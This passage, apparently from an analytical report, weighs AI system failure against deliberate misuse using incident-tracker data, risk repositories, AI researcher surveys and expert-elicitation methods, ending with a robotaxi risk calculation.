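For high-stakes settings, the most useful figure would be the split by intent among incidents that badly injured or killed people, because it comes closest to showing whether failure or misuse does more damage. The tracker's website has a filter that selects incidents with severe or catastrophic physical harm and sorts them by intent, but the result appears only in an interactive chart, not in the website's written findings. Giudici and colleagues used the downloadable data, which include ratings for physical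 harm, but they didn't compare those ratings with intent.

CSET's annotators classified 100 incidents by hand, labelling 72 as accidents, four as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. Eight of the 100 were fatal, and even if those included all four deliberate or expected incidents, at least four fatal incidents were accidents or unclear. The true number is probably higher, but the sample is small and mostly predates the spread of image and voice generators. CSET's "deliberate or expected" label also covers incidents in which the system behaved roughly as someone responsible for it expected, which need not involve malice.

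Over five years, malicious actors made up a growing share of the incidents in the tracker that caused moderate or severe harm of several kinds at once, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *High Severity Multiple Categories*. This is a reason not to assume that misuse is mostly trivial. But the kinds of harm include financial loss, invasion of privacy and harmful content, so an incident can qualify without anyone being physically hurt.

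If the MIT team published the split for severe physical harm, readers would still need to know how reliable the severity ratings are. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points from a human's. In the ten-incident pilot, the two experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Physical harm may be easier to judge than damage to democracy, because a rater can usually tell from an article whether someone died.

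Small error rates matter a lot when severe cases are rare. Suppose that 60 of the 1,498 incidents truly involved severe physical harm, and that the model listed all of them but also wrongly listed 2% of the other 1,438. About 29 cases, nearly a third of the list, would be false. If most of those were fraud, misuse would look more physically dangerous than it is. These numbers are invented, but a list of 60 or 90 incidents is short enough for two people to correct by reading every report and checking both the injury and the intent.

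### What risk documents list

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the risks of AI. They judged 35% of the risks to be intentional and 35% unintentional, and found no clearly stated intent for the other 30%. They attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions.

The even split reflects how often documents mention each kind of risk. Slattery and colleagues didn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so a typing error in a translation and an engineered pandemic would count equally. A risk that ten documents mention counts ten times, and documents with longer lists have more influence.

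The way they chose documents probably reduces the share of failures in their collection. They wanted classifications that apply across many industries, so they left out those that cover only one, such as medicine. Engineers who work on cars or medical devices usually write for their own industry, and they have to consider ordinary faults in detail. A collection that included their hazard lists might contain many more unintentional risks. Even so, more than three-quarters of the 74 documents covered system safety and failures, so the people who classify AI's risks don't seem to have overlooked failures.

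### What AI researchers worry about

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers several times. It received 352 responses in 2016 (a response rate of about 21%), 738 in 2022 (about 17%) and 2,778 in 2023 (about 15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which invited people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

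In one question, respondents rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, choosing from no concern, a little, substantial or extreme. The table lists the five scenarios most often rated as deserving substantial or extreme concern.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
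| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Two of the five scenarios clearly describe people using AI to harm or control others. Those about false information and public opinion could also involve deliberate misuse, though people can spread a false story because they believe it. The scenario closest to a system failure, in which a powerful AI with wrongly set goals causes a catastrophe, ranked below all five.

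The result is weak evidence against Dietterich's ranking, because the list had no ordinary malfunctions, such as a car that fails to see a pedestrian or software that misses a tumour. The scenarios also covered thirty years, while Dietterich was mainly talking about machines that companies were already building. The survey does show that, by 2023, many AI researchers took deliberate misuse seriously.

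The low response rate adds some uncertainty. If 15% of those invited replied and 73% of them were worried about dangerous groups, the worried respondents were about 11% of everyone invited. The other 85% did not give their views, so the true share could be anywhere from 11% to 96%. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer a survey about its future.

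Wording can matter even more. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close, but the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since a change in wording can move an answer by 69 years, a difference of a few percentage points between two worries doesn't mean much.

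There doesn't seem to be a well-known survey that asks safety engineers or roboticists to compare failure with misuse, though one would be more relevant to cars and rescue robots. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, but asked how hard it was to know which AI harms have the greatest impact, not whether failure or misuse was the larger risk. Of the 19 who worked in finance, consulting or technology companies, ten chose one of the two answers at the "easy" end of the scale and six chose one at the "hard" end. Some of the confidence among those ten is probably misplaced, given how little anyone has measured.

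### Where opinion helps

Experts can describe dangers that have not yet hurt anyone and so do not appear in incident databases. They can also explain how an attack would work and what would have to go wrong for it to succeed. A security engineer who knows a fleet's software may have a good idea of how hard the fleet would be to take over, even if nobody has tried.

Experts are much less reliable at estimating rates from such knowledge. For example, they expected AI to more than double the success rate of novices in the laboratory trial, but the trial found no clear difference. Those forecasts covered a defined task over eight weeks, so forecasts about dangerous groups over thirty years deserve less confidence.

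Surveying more experts doesn't necessarily improve the results, because they may all rely on the same news stories and research papers. In a Delphi study, experts typically answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues published one in June 2026 in which 272 experts prioritized AI risks. This method can clear up misunderstandings and show where experts still disagree, but reaching agreement doesn't produce new data.

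A robotaxi company could still use expert opinion in the break-even calculation. It could ask several security engineers separately to estimate $p$, the yearly chance of an attack on its whole fleet, and compare their estimates with the threshold. If the threshold were 1% and every estimate were above 5%, the company would have a reason to work on attacks first, unless preventing them cost far more. If the estimates ranged from 0.01% to 10%, averaging them would hide the disagreement. The company would do better to look for a measure worth taking at either figure, such as splitting the fleet into separate groups.
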